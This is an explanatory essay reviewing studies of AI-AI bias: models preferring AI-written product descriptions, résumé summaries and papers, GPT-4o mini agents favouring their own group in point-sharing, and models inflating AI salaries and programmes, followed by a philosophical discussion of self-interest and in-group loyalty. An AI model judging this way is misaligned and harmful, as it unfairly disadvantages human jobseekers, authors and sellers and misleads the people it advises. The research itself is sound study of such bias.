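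| Chooser | GPT-3.5's text | GPT-4's text | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74% | 89% | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 | 62% | 88% | 75% |
| Average | 68% | 88.5% | 78.25% |

Both models chose the AI-described product more often when GPT-4 had written the description than when GPT-3.5 had, GPT-4 by 26 points and GPT-3.5 by 15, so self-preference does not explain all of GPT-4's gap. Across the four pairings of chooser and writer, the average rate was 78.25%. The average was 10.25 points higher for GPT-4's text (88.5%) and 3.25 points lower when GPT-4 was the chooser (75%). Without any self-preference premium, GPT-4 should therefore have chosen its own text 78.25 + 10.25 − 3.25 = 85.25% of the time. The actual rate was 2.75 points higher. GPT-3.5's rate for its own text was also 2.75 points above its prediction, and each model's rate for the other's text was 2.75 points below its prediction. The premium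 is the difference between these deviations, 5.5 points.

In a complete table like this one, a shortcut is to subtract the average of the cells where a model judges another model's text from the average of the cells where it judges its own, which gives 81 − 75.5 = 5.5. The same calculation for the preprint's paper abstracts gives −0.5. However, four cells are too few to tell such figures from noise, and both models come from OpenAI.

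Żatuchin tested all combinations of five writers and five choosers for each kind of item, collecting 21,828 valid choices. The self-preference premium was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. The pooled premium was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. To test whether chance could explain this result, Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of pairing the five writers with the five choosers as "self". Seventeen of these pairings gave a pooled premium at least as large as the real one.

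The five models chose products with GPT-4's descriptions between 41 and 59 points more often than people did. In these data, any extra preference a model has for its own descriptions is therefore small compared with the preference all five share. The test would have detected a true extra preference of five points 97% of the time, but it provides little evidence about one smaller than about three points. It also did not detect GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favouring each other's descriptions, although a single pair of related models is weak evidence either way.

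The film result is the least settled. Treating every choice as independent would give a clear own-model premium for films, but Żatuchin rejects this analysis because the cells varied far more than independent choices would, partly because of GPT-3.5's erratic answers. Films were also the only items that the models described from memory. A model may have judged its own summary more accurate because it matched what the model recalled about the film, which could produce a real premium without any preference for its own style.

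Żatuchin runs Rankfor.AI, which sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and he states that the result bears on its business. If models share the same preferences, a text written to appeal to one will also appeal to the others. The underlying counts are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation.

The five models acting as choosers picked GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, but GPT-3.5's only 55% to 76% of the time. If they were reacting only to AI authorship, they should have picked GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's descriptions about equally often. They are more likely to be reacting to features that are more common in GPT-4's prose.

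### An own-model effect in question answering

An own-model effect did appear in an experiment on factual questions. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models a question with two short passages, one from Wikipedia and one written by a language model. Only one passage led to the correct answer. On one collection of questions, GPT-4 answered correctly 91.3% of the time when its own passage was the right one, but only 17.7% when the Wikipedia passage was. It had answered all the questions in the latter group correctly when it saw only the Wikipedia passage.

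The models also favoured passages by other models, though usually less than their own. Żatuchin applied his method to these results and obtained a premium of 0.148. This is not directly comparable with the 0.019 for offers, because Tan and colleagues used a scale from −1 (always following the retrieved passage) to 1 (always following the generated one). As a share of choices, the premium is about seven percentage points. Its 95% interval barely excludes zero, and passages by related models had nearly the same advantage as a model's own.

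Żatuchin's main reservation is that a model's own passage also repeats the answer the model would give without it, so the model may favour the passage because the two agree. Tan and colleagues had partly addressed this by asking the models each question without any passage and keeping only the cases where the unaided answer differed from both passages. In these cases, GPT-3.5 still followed its own passage 67.8% of the time and the Wikipedia passage 12.9% of the time.

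For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, the shortcut above gives a premium of 0.13 before applying the same filter and 0.115 after on one collection of questions. On the other, the premium was 0.11 both times. Agreement with a prior belief therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the premium. The comparison is rough because each pair of models had different questions, and because a model that writes a passage contradicting its own answer can't have held a firm belief.

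Much of the general preference for generated passages came from their form. The Wikipedia passages were fragments of about 100 words, whereas the generated ones were complete. When Tan and colleagues cut longer generated passages to the same length, Llama 2 13B's preference on their scale fell from 0.61 to 0.22 and GPT-3.5's from 0.75 to 0.48. Generated passages also repeated more of the question's wording, and the models preferred them more strongly when this difference was larger.

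A more recent experiment found no effect of authorship once the content was equal. Ross, Koopman and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, had language models and simpler programs rewrite or shorten the same retrieved documents, then measured how accurately other models answered questions from them. Accuracy depended on whether the new version still contained the answer. Among versions that kept it equally often, those by simpler programs scored within one or two points of the AI-written one, and models answered no more accurately from text by their own family. Prose has more influence when a model compares two descriptions of the same product, perhaps because it has no factual question to check them against.

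### Search engines and the origin of the taste

Before a model can choose a web page, a search system has to find it. Many search systems use a retriever, a program that converts queries and passages into lists of numbers and uses them to rank the passages by how well they match the query. Earlier work found that retrievers rank AI-written passages above human ones with the same meaning. Two studies from 2026 trace this preference to training.

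Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five trained mainly on examples of relevant passages favoured AI-written text in every collection, while the other eight had mixed preferences. Training three of those eight on MS MARCO, a large set of queries with passages that people had marked as relevant, shifted all three towards AI-written text. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, report that such training reversed the preference of one retriever, Contriever. On scientific claims, its score went from 19.9 in favour of human text to 25.5 in favour of AI text. The score is the difference between the retriever's results for the two kinds of text as a percentage of their average, so the maximum is 200.

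Huang and colleagues propose that retrievers favour AI text because they learn to reward features that it happens to share with relevant passages in their training data. In MS MARCO, the passages marked as relevant tend to be more predictable than the rest and to use slightly more specific words, and AI-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever can therefore learn this preference without seeing any AI text, as MS MARCO dates from 2016, before models of this kind were writing web pages. The two features can be only part of the explanation, since each is very weakly correlated with the retrievers' scores. Xion and Nejdl also found that predictability explained little.

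Retrievers are much simpler than the models in Laurito and colleagues' experiments, so the result does not apply directly to them. But it shows that a preference for AI-written text can arise without any ability to recognise AI authorship, and that systems trained on the same data can acquire the same preference.

Chatbots cite some AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and a detection program classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. This does not show that the chatbots prefer AI-written pages, because an impartial search engine would cite them at the same rate if they made up 16% of the suitable pages on the web.

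### Evidence from newer models

All five models in the main experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin's re-analysis has the same limit. The experiment needs repeating with current models, because the evidence on newer models comes from tests that differ from it in important ways.

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) comes closest to testing whether models favour offers described by AI. In its simulated shop, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight products. The researchers recorded each product's share of purchases, then had a second model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buyer. According to MediaCat UK's *AI shopping agents prefer bot-written copy, study finds*, the rewriting raised the product's market share by 2.69% on average, though it usually had little effect.

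That effect is much smaller than the 89% in Laurito and colleagues' product test might suggest, but the two experiments measure different things. In the simulated shop, the products differed and the buyer could see their prices, so the description was only one influence among several. The rewriting model also had information on how well every competitor was selling and could tailor its text to it, so its success would not have been evidence of a general preference for AI style. The small average effect suggests that prose matters most when little else separates the options.

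The literary test by Haverals and Martin is a clearer exception to the shared taste. Without authorship labels, the models showed no preference between GPT-4's imitations and Queneau's originals, and repeat tests gave the same result. People slightly preferred the imitations, so the AI–AI bias was, if anything, negative. Judges had to choose the text that better fitted a named style, which gave the models a definite standard. Queneau was also an accomplished stylist, unlike most people who write product descriptions.

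Work on AI search engines by Wu, Zhong and colleagues, cited by Żatuchin, provides some evidence that newer models share preferences. They inferred rules for the kind of web content that Gemini, GPT and Claude favour, and between 79% and 84% of the rules were common to all three. These rules concern web content in general, so they don't show that the shared preferences favour AI authors. The next section describes a hiring experiment on newer models in a setting closer to that of Laurito and colleagues.

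### The gate tax

If models choose among offers and prefer AI-written descriptions, people who write their own will lose business or opportunities. To avoid this, they would have to pay for access to a model good enough to write the description, a cost Laurito and colleagues call a "gate tax". In Vice's *AIs Are Playing Favorites and Humans Are Losing*, Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers, advises anyone who suspects that an AI will judge their work to put it through an AI first.

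A model that favours offers described by AI harms people who lack the money or skill to use AI writing tools. It also harms people who do use them, because they must spend money or effort to protect themselves from a flaw in the model. If social bias explains part of the model's preference, the people who most need this protection may be the least able to get it.

Laurito and colleagues also describe a more speculative future in which AI agents trade on their own account and only they, or the companies that own them, have access to the best models. Human sellers could not buy access to those models at any price, and AI agents might come to deal mainly with one another. Economists disagree about how long such discrimination would last. In Gary Becker's classic model, perfect competition gradually removes the effect of biased employers, because they pass over good workers. In later models,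 bias can persist when finding a better partner takes time or money.

The models' shared taste lowers the tax, since a seller needs only one good model to satisfy every chooser. But it also weakens the competition that Becker's argument relies on. A seller rejected by one biased buyer can normally go to an unbiased one, but models with the same taste would all reject the same human-written offer.

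## Partiality towards AI in hiring, sharing out resources and giving advice

Language models' shared preference for AI-written prose could keep people from getting jobs, because employers already use these models to screen applications. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested nine models as résumé screeners, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, which are somewhat newer than the models Laurito and colleagues used.

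### Résumés

Xu and colleagues began with 2,245 résumés from the website LiveCareer, which jobseekers in 24 occupations had written before AI writing tools became common. They replaced only the summary, a short paragraph in which applicants introduce themselves. A model read the résumé without its summary and wrote a new summary of 30 to 80 words. The same model was then shown the human summary and its own, in random order, and chose the stronger candidate.

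The researchers took two measures of bias from work on discrimination by algorithms. The first, statistical parity, compares how often the judge picks each kind of summary. A judge that picks its own summary in 90 of 100 pairs and the human one in 10 has a gap of 80 percentage points. Eight of the nine judges favoured their own summaries on this measure, by between 26 and 98 points. But a judge would also have a large gap if its summaries were better.

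The second measure, equal opportunity, takes quality into account by asking how often the better summary wins:

bias = (rate at which the judge picks its own summary when that is the better one) − (rate at which it picks the human summary when that is the better one).

Suppose the judge's summary is better in 60 pairs and the human one in 40. If the judge picks its own summary in 57 of the 60 and the human one in 10 of the 40, it picks the better summary 95% of the time when that summary is its own and 25% of the time when it is the human one, so the bias is 70 percentage points. A judge with the same error rate in both cases would have a bias of zero.

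Xu and colleagues had no answer key for résumés, so they approximated this measure in two ways. They used a regression to estimate how strongly a judge would favour its own summary over a human one with the same measurable features, such as length, tone, use of pronouns and overlap with the rest of the résumé. They also paid 18 annotators to pick the better summary in a sample of pairs.

In the regression, the six larger judges had biases of 67 to 82 points against human-written summaries. GPT-4o's bias of 82 points means that it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time if the measured features were equal. Smaller models were less biased, with 28 points for Mistral 7B, 12 for Llama 3.2 3B and no bias for the 1B version. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B also tended to choose their own summaries even when the annotators had preferred the human-written ones.

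The judges were much less consistent when the competing summary came from another model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by about 18. Llama 3.3 70B showed no clear preference. When the researchers used the annotators' verdicts as the standard, no model significantly favoured itself over another. Most of the bias in this study is therefore better described as a shared preference for model-written text than as self-preference, which matches Żatuchin's result for products, papers and films.

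### Whether the résumé comparison was fair

The models saw the whole résumé when they wrote their summaries, but the judge saw only the two summaries. In one example from Xu and colleagues' paper, the applicant's own summary says they want a job in customer service and mentions a friendly attitude. GPT-4o's summary of the same person adds a university degree, fluency in two languages and experience as a teacher and nursing aide. The researchers instructed the judge to consider relevance, skills and experience, so an impartial reader would have good reason to prefer GPT-4o's version.

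The regression can remove only part of this advantage. Length and overlap with the résumé partly indicate how informative a summary is, but they don't show when one summary mentions a degree that the other omits. The 67 to 82 points therefore probably include some reasonable preference for the more informative summary.

Xu and colleagues also ran a version that avoids most of this problem. Each model polished the applicant's own summary, with instructions not to add or remove information. The table compares the two versions in percentage points, converted from the published regression coefficients with the study's formula.

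| Judge | Bias when the model wrote a new summary | Bias when the model polished the human one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 69 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 78 | 47 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 64 |
| GPT-4o mini | 68 | 54 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | 63 |

The bias shrank for every judge in the table but remained large. Even at the smallest figure, 47 points, the judge would choose its own version about 74% of the time. The polished version gives the better estimate of how much these models favour AI prose when the facts are nearly the same.

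Polishing can also make a summary better, and human employers may reward it too. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment by Wiles and colleagues in which help from a writing program increased jobseekers' chances of being hired. Measuring the AI–AI bias therefore requires a human comparison, and the human evidence here is limited. Each comparison had three annotators, who judged 30 pairs each. The annotators also had a different task from the judges. They could open the original résumé and chose the summary that represented it more effectively, while the judges chose the stronger candidate without seeing the résumé. The judges might therefore favor a summary that exaggerated an applicant's record, even if the annotators rejected it.

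To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in the 24 occupations. In each of 30 rounds per occupation, they pooled two summaries for each of five applicants, one written by the applicant and one by the judge model. The judge then picked four of the ten. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. Averaged over three judges, the summaries written by the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those written by applicants, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting and smallest in those such as agriculture.

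These percentages are probably too high for real hiring. The simulation again hid the rest of the résumé, where a judge would normally find the degree or language skills that an applicant's own summary had left out. Because it also included no applicants who had used a different model, it can't show that jobseekers gain by finding out which model an employer uses. The weak preferences between models suggest that almost any capable one would help. Applicants who write for themselves would still face the "gate tax" that Laurito and colleagues describe.

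### Scientific papers under review

In peer review, too, models now judge papers that other models helped to write. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where a model-based system produced its reviews in less than 24 hours. Participants who answered a survey preferred these reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey measured how useful people found the reviews, not whether the system was fair to human authors.

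*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) simulated peer review and found a large advantage for AI-written papers. The researchers took 100 human papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR and generated 100 more on the same topics, using DeepSeek-R1 for the ideas and DeepSeek-V3 for the writing. DeepSeek-R1 also played the reviewers, accepting papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. It accepted 78% of the AI-written papers and 49% of the human ones. Reviewers built on GPT-4o, Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern, so the gap can't be due only to DeepSeek-R1 favoring its own ideas or DeepSeek prose.

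Human annotators disagreed with the model reviewer. They compared 15 pairs of papers on the same topic and preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the AI-written one in 33.3%. But the researchers chose the 15 pairs where the model's scores most favoured the AI paper, so people and models would probably disagree less about a typical pair.

The AI-written papers also had an unfair advantage because their experiments never took place. To save time, the system predicted the results and wrote them up as if they were real, so a reviewer who sees only the finished paper may be responding to tidier results as well as to the prose. Li, Gu and colleagues avoided this problem in a second test, in which a model reworded human papers while keeping the content. Polishing 40% of the text raised the average score from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase of 0.25 is almost as large as the 0.28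 gap between human and AI-written papers in the main test, so style alone could account for much of the gap.

The model reviewers also gave lower scores to human papers that discussed risks, bias or limitations in negative terms. This would disadvantage some human authors even if the reviewers had no preference for AI-written prose.

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. It estimated from word frequencies how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if that share exceeded 15%. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews rated papers that were not AI-assisted 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and rated AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. At first sight, the difference of 0.38 points suggests that AI-assisted reviewers favoured AI-assisted papers.

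Most of that difference disappeared when Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, the extra favour was 0.10 points and no longer statistically significant. This is probably because AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers, and a larger share of AI-assisted papers are weak. Suppose these reviewers add one point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones, whether or not AI helped write them. If half of the AI-assisted papers are weak but only a quarter of the others are, the AI-assisted papers gain 0.5 points on average and the others gain 0.25. The reviewers would then appear to favour AI-assisted papers.

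Sharma and colleagues found the same thing when GPT-4o wrote whole reviews by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, which helped weak papers most. Across their ICLR 2025 sample, it was 0.63 points more generous to AI-assisted papers than to the rest, but the difference was close to zero among accepted papers.

These findings make a strong general bias unlikely in real reviewing, but they don't contradict the polishing test of Li, Gu and colleagues. Many of the AI-assisted papers in the conference records were probably human work with some AI phrasing, and the human reviewers who used AI may have decided on the score first and used a model only to write the comments. Sharma and colleagues also had only 29 to 173 AI-assisted papers in each quality group, so they could have missed a moderate bias.

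By contrast, *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI researchers, found that AI reviewers gave AI-generated papers lower average scores than human-written ones. This held both among papers that human experts had accepted and among those they had rejected. The result is evidence against a strong preference for AI authors, although the AI-generated papers may have been weaker within each group.

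A reviewer can also harm good papers without favouring any type of author. For 8,015 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared how well human and AI scores predicted the final decision. When an accepted paper was compared with a rejected one, the average human score was higher for the accepted paper about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71% of the time. This may overstate the human reviewers' advantage, because the people who made the decisions could have given the human scores more weight.

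### Dividing points between groups

In hiring and peer review, the models judged pieces of writing. An experiment on sharing out resources involves no writing to judge, so it comes closer to testing in-group partiality. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, adapted a task that the psychologist Henri Tajfel had used with people. They set up 64 agents, all copies of OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, and gave each one the role of a student at the same school. In the first setting, they divided the agents at random into two groups that differed only in name.

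Each agent then divided points between two other students by choosing one of 13 columns in a table. In one table, column 1 gave the first student 18 points and the second 6, column 7 gave each of them 12, and column 13 gave the first 7 and the second 18. An agent never received points from its own choice. The two students could be from the agent's group, from the other group, or one from each. In mixed pairs, the student from the agent's own group always came first, so choosing a lower column number favoured that group more.

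Wang and colleagues used three kinds of table, which differed in how much the second student lost when the first gained. In the second setting, all 64 agents formed one group, and the researchers told them that everyone in the other group was human. The table below gives the average column agents chose, where 7 is neutral.

| Cost of favouring the first student | Both students in the agent's group | Mixed pair, other group AI | Mixed pair, other group human |
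|---|---|---|---|
| Other student loses about twice what the first gains | 6.78 | 4.67 | 6.73 |
| Other student loses about as much | 6.84 | 4.17 | 6.72 |
| Other student loses about half as much | 6.78 | 2.84 | 6.95 |

The agents clearly favoured their own group when the other group also consisted of AI agents. They did so even in the first row, where column 1 gives 12 points to one student and takes 21 from the other. The shift was largest in the third row, perhaps partly because favouring one side there also increases the total, from −4 points in column 7 to +5 in column 1.

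The bias disappeared when the agents believed that the other group was human. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to favour its own side from human writing, but that a learned norm of fairness to people normally suppresses this tendency. The norm seems to depend on the agent believing that the people are real. When the researchers led agents to doubt this, the agents again gave less to the people than to their own group.

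This is weaker evidence of loyalty to AI than the paper's title suggests. The agents in the first setting were playing students and had no reason to treat their group as the AI side, since both groups were AI. In one explanation the paper quotes, an agent gives 19 points to its "classmate in Group A" and −14 to a student from Group B because it wants to support its own group. A person playing a student might give the same reason. When one group was AI and the other human, and the agents accepted this division as real, they treated both groups equally.

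The instructions may also have encouraged favouritism. They told each agent that its final outcome depended on what others gave it, so agents could have helped their own group to invite favours in return. All the agents ran on GPT-4o mini, so the experiment measures how that model responds to different roles. It does not show how 64 independent decision-makers, or a more capable model, would behave.

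Language models had shown a similar tendency before. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences beginning with phrases such as "We are" and "They are". Nearly all the base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, wrote more positively about "we" and more negatively about "they". Some assistant models did the same. A model can learn this from text in which people praise their own side, and the "we" in such text is almost always a group of people. The result therefore explains why agents might favour an arbitrary Group A but gives no reason to expect them to favour AI.

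### AI as a subject of advice

Models also give advice on choices where AI is one of the options, such as which field to study or which job to take. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) tested whether models rate AI too highly in such cases. They tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the evidence is much more recent than most of the work on AI-written prose.

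In the first experiment, each model answered 100 requests for five recommendations about investments, fields of study, careers or start-ups. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, and when it did, its average rank was 1.23, so it usually came first. It was in nearly every list about study and start-ups, but in only 61% of those about careers and 41% of those about investments. No one knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists, so Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias. Their questions also asked for the best or most promising options at present, which tends to bring up AI.

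The second experiment compared the models' salary estimates with US government records. Trabelsi and colleagues matched 1,002 AI jobs with 1,002 other jobs in the same year, state, industry and official occupation, and at the same wage level. The models overestimated the AI salaries by 11.0% on average and the others by 3.5%. The researchers also replaced the title of a non-AI job with that of its AI match, keeping every other detail the same. This raised the predicted salary by about 10%, whereas the AI jobs in the records paid only 2.7% more than their matches.

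The title clearly changed the estimates, but the records don't show how much of that change was a mistake. They list the prevailing wage, a standard rate for an occupation in a particular area that employers report when they apply to hire skilled foreign workers. Matched jobs had the same occupation code, state and wage level, so their standard rates could differ only slightly, even if employers pay well above those rates for AI work. If they do, some of the extra 10% would be accurate.

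The third experiment used a firmer benchmark, the number of degrees and other qualifications that American college programmes awarded between 2022 and 2024. The models saw a description of each programme, including its size in the previous year if a record existed, and estimated how many awards it made. The researchers compared 304 yearly records of AI programmes with 304 from related fields, such as computer science and cybersecurity. They defined a model's error as

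error = log[(1 + estimated awards) / (1 + actual awards)],

where adding 1 allows the formula to work for programmes that made no awards. The models overestimated the AI programmes by about 28% more than the others. If a model's estimate for an ordinary computing programme were 10% too high on this scale, its estimate for a comparable AI programme would be about 41% too high, because 1.10 × 1.28 is about 1.41.

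All 11 models overestimated AI programmes more than the others. The difference rose to 39% when Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI only with computer science, so a general enthusiasm for technology can't explain the result. But about a third of the yearly records showed no awards, and the difference fell to 15% for programmes with a record from the previous year. The models may have been especially likely to overestimate how quickly new AI programmes produce graduates.

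All of these results could occur without a model regarding AI as its own group. Trabelsi and colleagues point out that public discussion, and so the training data, links AI with growth and future value. A model that has learned from thousands of articles about high AI salaries and booming AI courses will tend to repeat their optimism. It would make the same mistake even if it had no information that it was an AI system. Those who gain from a high estimate are also human, such as an engineer negotiating pay or a college advertising its course.

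The researchers mention two other possible causes. First, models learn that they are AI assistants, and training on human approval may reward answers that sound ambitious. Second, later models may be trained on text written by earlier ones, which may reinforce the same optimism. Only the model's identity as an AI assistant resembles in-group partiality, and the experiments did not test its effect separately.

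Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. One would repeat the estimates for other heavily promoted fields, such as quantum computing. If models overestimated those just as much, hype would be enough to explain the overestimates. The other would change the model's assigned identity, as Lehr and colleagues did. In-group partiality should weaken when the model takes the role of a human adviser, but hype in the training data should raise the estimates under any assigned identity.

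### Human experts and algorithms

A model may also have to decide whether to rely on a person or a machine. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested this in two ways, with opposite results. In one test, run in mid-2024, eight models rated from 1 to 100 how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks, from diagnosing disease to recommending music. Every model gave the experts a higher average rating, by 5 to 31 points. This resembles the distrust of algorithms that psychologists have found in people.

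In the second test, the models placed bets instead of giving opinions. For each of six tasks, a model saw ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. One of the two had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The model then bet $100 on one of them to make the next prediction. Since the algorithm was the better predictor in half the trials, a perfect bettor would have chosen it half the time. The models chose it about 70% of the time when predicting students' performance or repeat offending. For heart disease, they chose the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

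The models' skill at reading the figures can't explain this difference, because they showed no consistent preference when both predictors were algorithms. They may have learned the research finding that algorithms often predict better than experts. That would be a sensible starting assumption, but it is a poor reason to bet on an algorithm that has been right 50% of the time over an expert who has been right 90% of the time. The larger model in each family made this mistake less often.

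Bo and colleagues repeated both tests in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new models did not show the earlier preference for human experts in the trust ratings. The average gap was close to zero for most of them, but all six rated the algorithm above the expert more often than the reverse. In the betting test, the new models were much better at choosing the more accurate predictor. They still tended to do better when that predictor was the algorithm, though this effect was smaller than before and fell just short of statistical significance.

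An algorithm that predicts heart disease is not a language model, so a language model that rates it as trustworthy is not necessarily favouring its own kind. In a variation on the 2024 ratings, Bo and colleagues replaced "algorithm" with "LLM agent", a closer match to the models doing the rating. The models gave the LLM agent lower trust ratings. An in-group preference would have raised the ratings, so the result suggests that at least these older models did not have one.

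## Whether this partiality is a form of self-interest

The usual reason for trusting an AI official is that it has no motive to be unfair. Albania's prime minister appealed to this when he said that Diella has no personal interests and no cousins. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Self-interest is what corrupts human officials.
2. Self-interest is the pursuit of gain for oneself or for one's own, such as relatives and friends.
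3. A language model gains nothing from its decisions, and has no relatives or friends who could.
4. A language model is therefore free of what corrupts human officials.

The first premise has a long tradition behind it. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, observes that many moral traditions see self-regard as the main obstacle to human goodness. But the conclusion that the model will be impartial follows only if self-interest is the only obstacle, or nearly the only one. An official who takes no bribes and has no family in the district can still favour applicants of his own faith. Partiality to one's own side does not require personal gain, so a model could have no self-interest and still be unfair.

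The third premise is also weaker than it looks, because gain need not be money. A favourable verdict can lead to a model being used more, or to its outputs becoming training data for a successor. These outcomes benefit the model only if things can be good or bad for it. Experiments on judging can show what a model's choices depend on, but they can't settle that question.

### Gain, loyalty and taste

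A chooser acts from self-interest when it picks an option because of a gain it expects for itself. The gain may be money, status, self-esteem or staying in operation, but it must be a reason for the choice and not just a result. A minister who owns shares in the best bidder profits from choosing it, but he does not act from self-interest if he would have chosen it without the shares. The gain must also be more than the satisfaction of getting one's way. Otherwise every choice would be self-interested, and the term could not be used to distinguish a corrupt official from an honest one.

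The second premise equates gain to oneself with gain to one's own family or group. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1971) distinguished the two in *Self and others*. He contrasted ordinary morality with Ethical Neutralism, the doctrine that one person's good matters no more than another's and that everyone's duty is to aim at the greatest total good. Most people believe they owe more to their own family or country, a view Broad called self-referential altruism. It is altruism because the benefit goes to someone else, often at a loss to the giver, and self-referential because the giver's reason is their own relation to the recipient, as when a mother goes hungry to feed a child because the child is *hers*.

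Broad also explained how this attitude could come to seem obviously right. Suppose the members of one society make sacrifices only for their own group, members of a second make none, and members of a third make them as readily for outsiders as for each other. The first society will tend to outlast the others, and its sentiments will spread by conquest and prestige. The attitude survives because it benefits the group, but its members need not hold it for that reason.

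Lehr and colleagues point out that language models have not faced the selection pressures thought to have given people their self-regard. Models could still pick up loyalties from text written by people who have them. A kind of selection could also act on models' preferences. If model judges choose the texts used to train later models, the features they reward will become more common, and the later models may reward them too. The experiments on preference leakage showed one step of this process. Small models learned habits from a larger model, and the larger model then favoured those habits. A preference could spread this way without any model aiming to spread it.

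In-group partiality and taste are two more distinct reasons for favouring someone. In-group partiality doesn't require a personal connection, so it can extend to strangers in the group. A taste is a response to features of the thing chosen. It can benefit the chooser's own kind by coincidence, or because the same upbringing or training produced both the taste and the things that satisfy it.

### Groups that exist only in name

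The psychologist Henri Tajfel, whose method Wang and colleagues adapted for AI agents, wanted to know whether people would favour their own group even without the shared history that families and countries have. Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas describe the original procedure in *Minimal Group Effect*. Participants aged 14 and 15 guessed how many dots had appeared on a screen, or said whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky. The researchers then told each participant privately which group they were in. The groups were supposedly based on these answers, but the researchers assigned them at random.

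Each participant then divided money between pairs of other participants, whom they knew only by code number and group. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, stress that the groups had no earlier quarrel and their members did not interact. Because nobody could award money to themselves, there was no rational link between favouring one's group and one's own earnings.

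Participants favoured their own group anyway, though fairness also influenced them. According to Lumen Learning, a textbook publisher, they divided the money roughly evenly when both recipients belonged to the same group, and unevenly when the recipients belonged to different groups. They also wanted their group to be ahead, even if it received less as a result. Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact in research*, gives the example of choosing 11 points for one's own group and 9 for the other when 12 and 11 were available, which gives up one point to widen the lead from one point to two. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, found that trying to maximise this difference had the clearest effect on the awards. The profit of one's own group had some effect, while the joint profit of both recipients had no significant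 effect.

Later experiments strengthened the case that group membership alone was enough to produce favouritism. Tajfel and Turner report that favouritism persisted when participants knew the groups were random, so a supposed similarity in taste could not explain it. In another experiment, participants divided awards between themselves and an anonymous partner. They gave themselves relatively less when the partner was from their own group than when the partner was from the other. A purely self-interested person would not have let the partner's group affect the division. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues describe a 2025 study that found in-group favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, though its strength varied.

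Critics objected that by mentioning groups, the experimenters hinted at the behaviour they expected. Tajfel and Turner reply that participants' later reports showed no common idea of how they ought to behave, and that very few participants were aware of the hypothesis. Tajfel adds that even if a hint caused the behaviour, one would still have to explain why it produced competition between groups so much more easily than fairness or cooperation. This defence is reasonable for experiments on people but weaker for experiments on language models, because developers train models to follow the cues in a prompt. A mention of two groups could therefore produce partisan answers from a model that would otherwise show no such preference.

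Two other explanations would make the favouritism a form of self-interest. Otten notes that participants may expect members of their own group to favour them in return, which would make their generosity a kind of exchange. In Tajfel and Turner's own theory, people want to think well of themselves and draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, so putting their group ahead would raise their self-esteem. If so, in-group partiality in people is partly a non-monetary form of self-interest.

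Otten also reviews an explanation that doesn't require a gain in self-esteem. Most people see themselves favourably, and they may extend this view to any group they join. Lehr and colleagues propose a similar link between "self" and "good" in language models. A model could therefore behave like Tajfel's participants without gaining anything comparable to self-esteem.

### "Mine" and "not mine"

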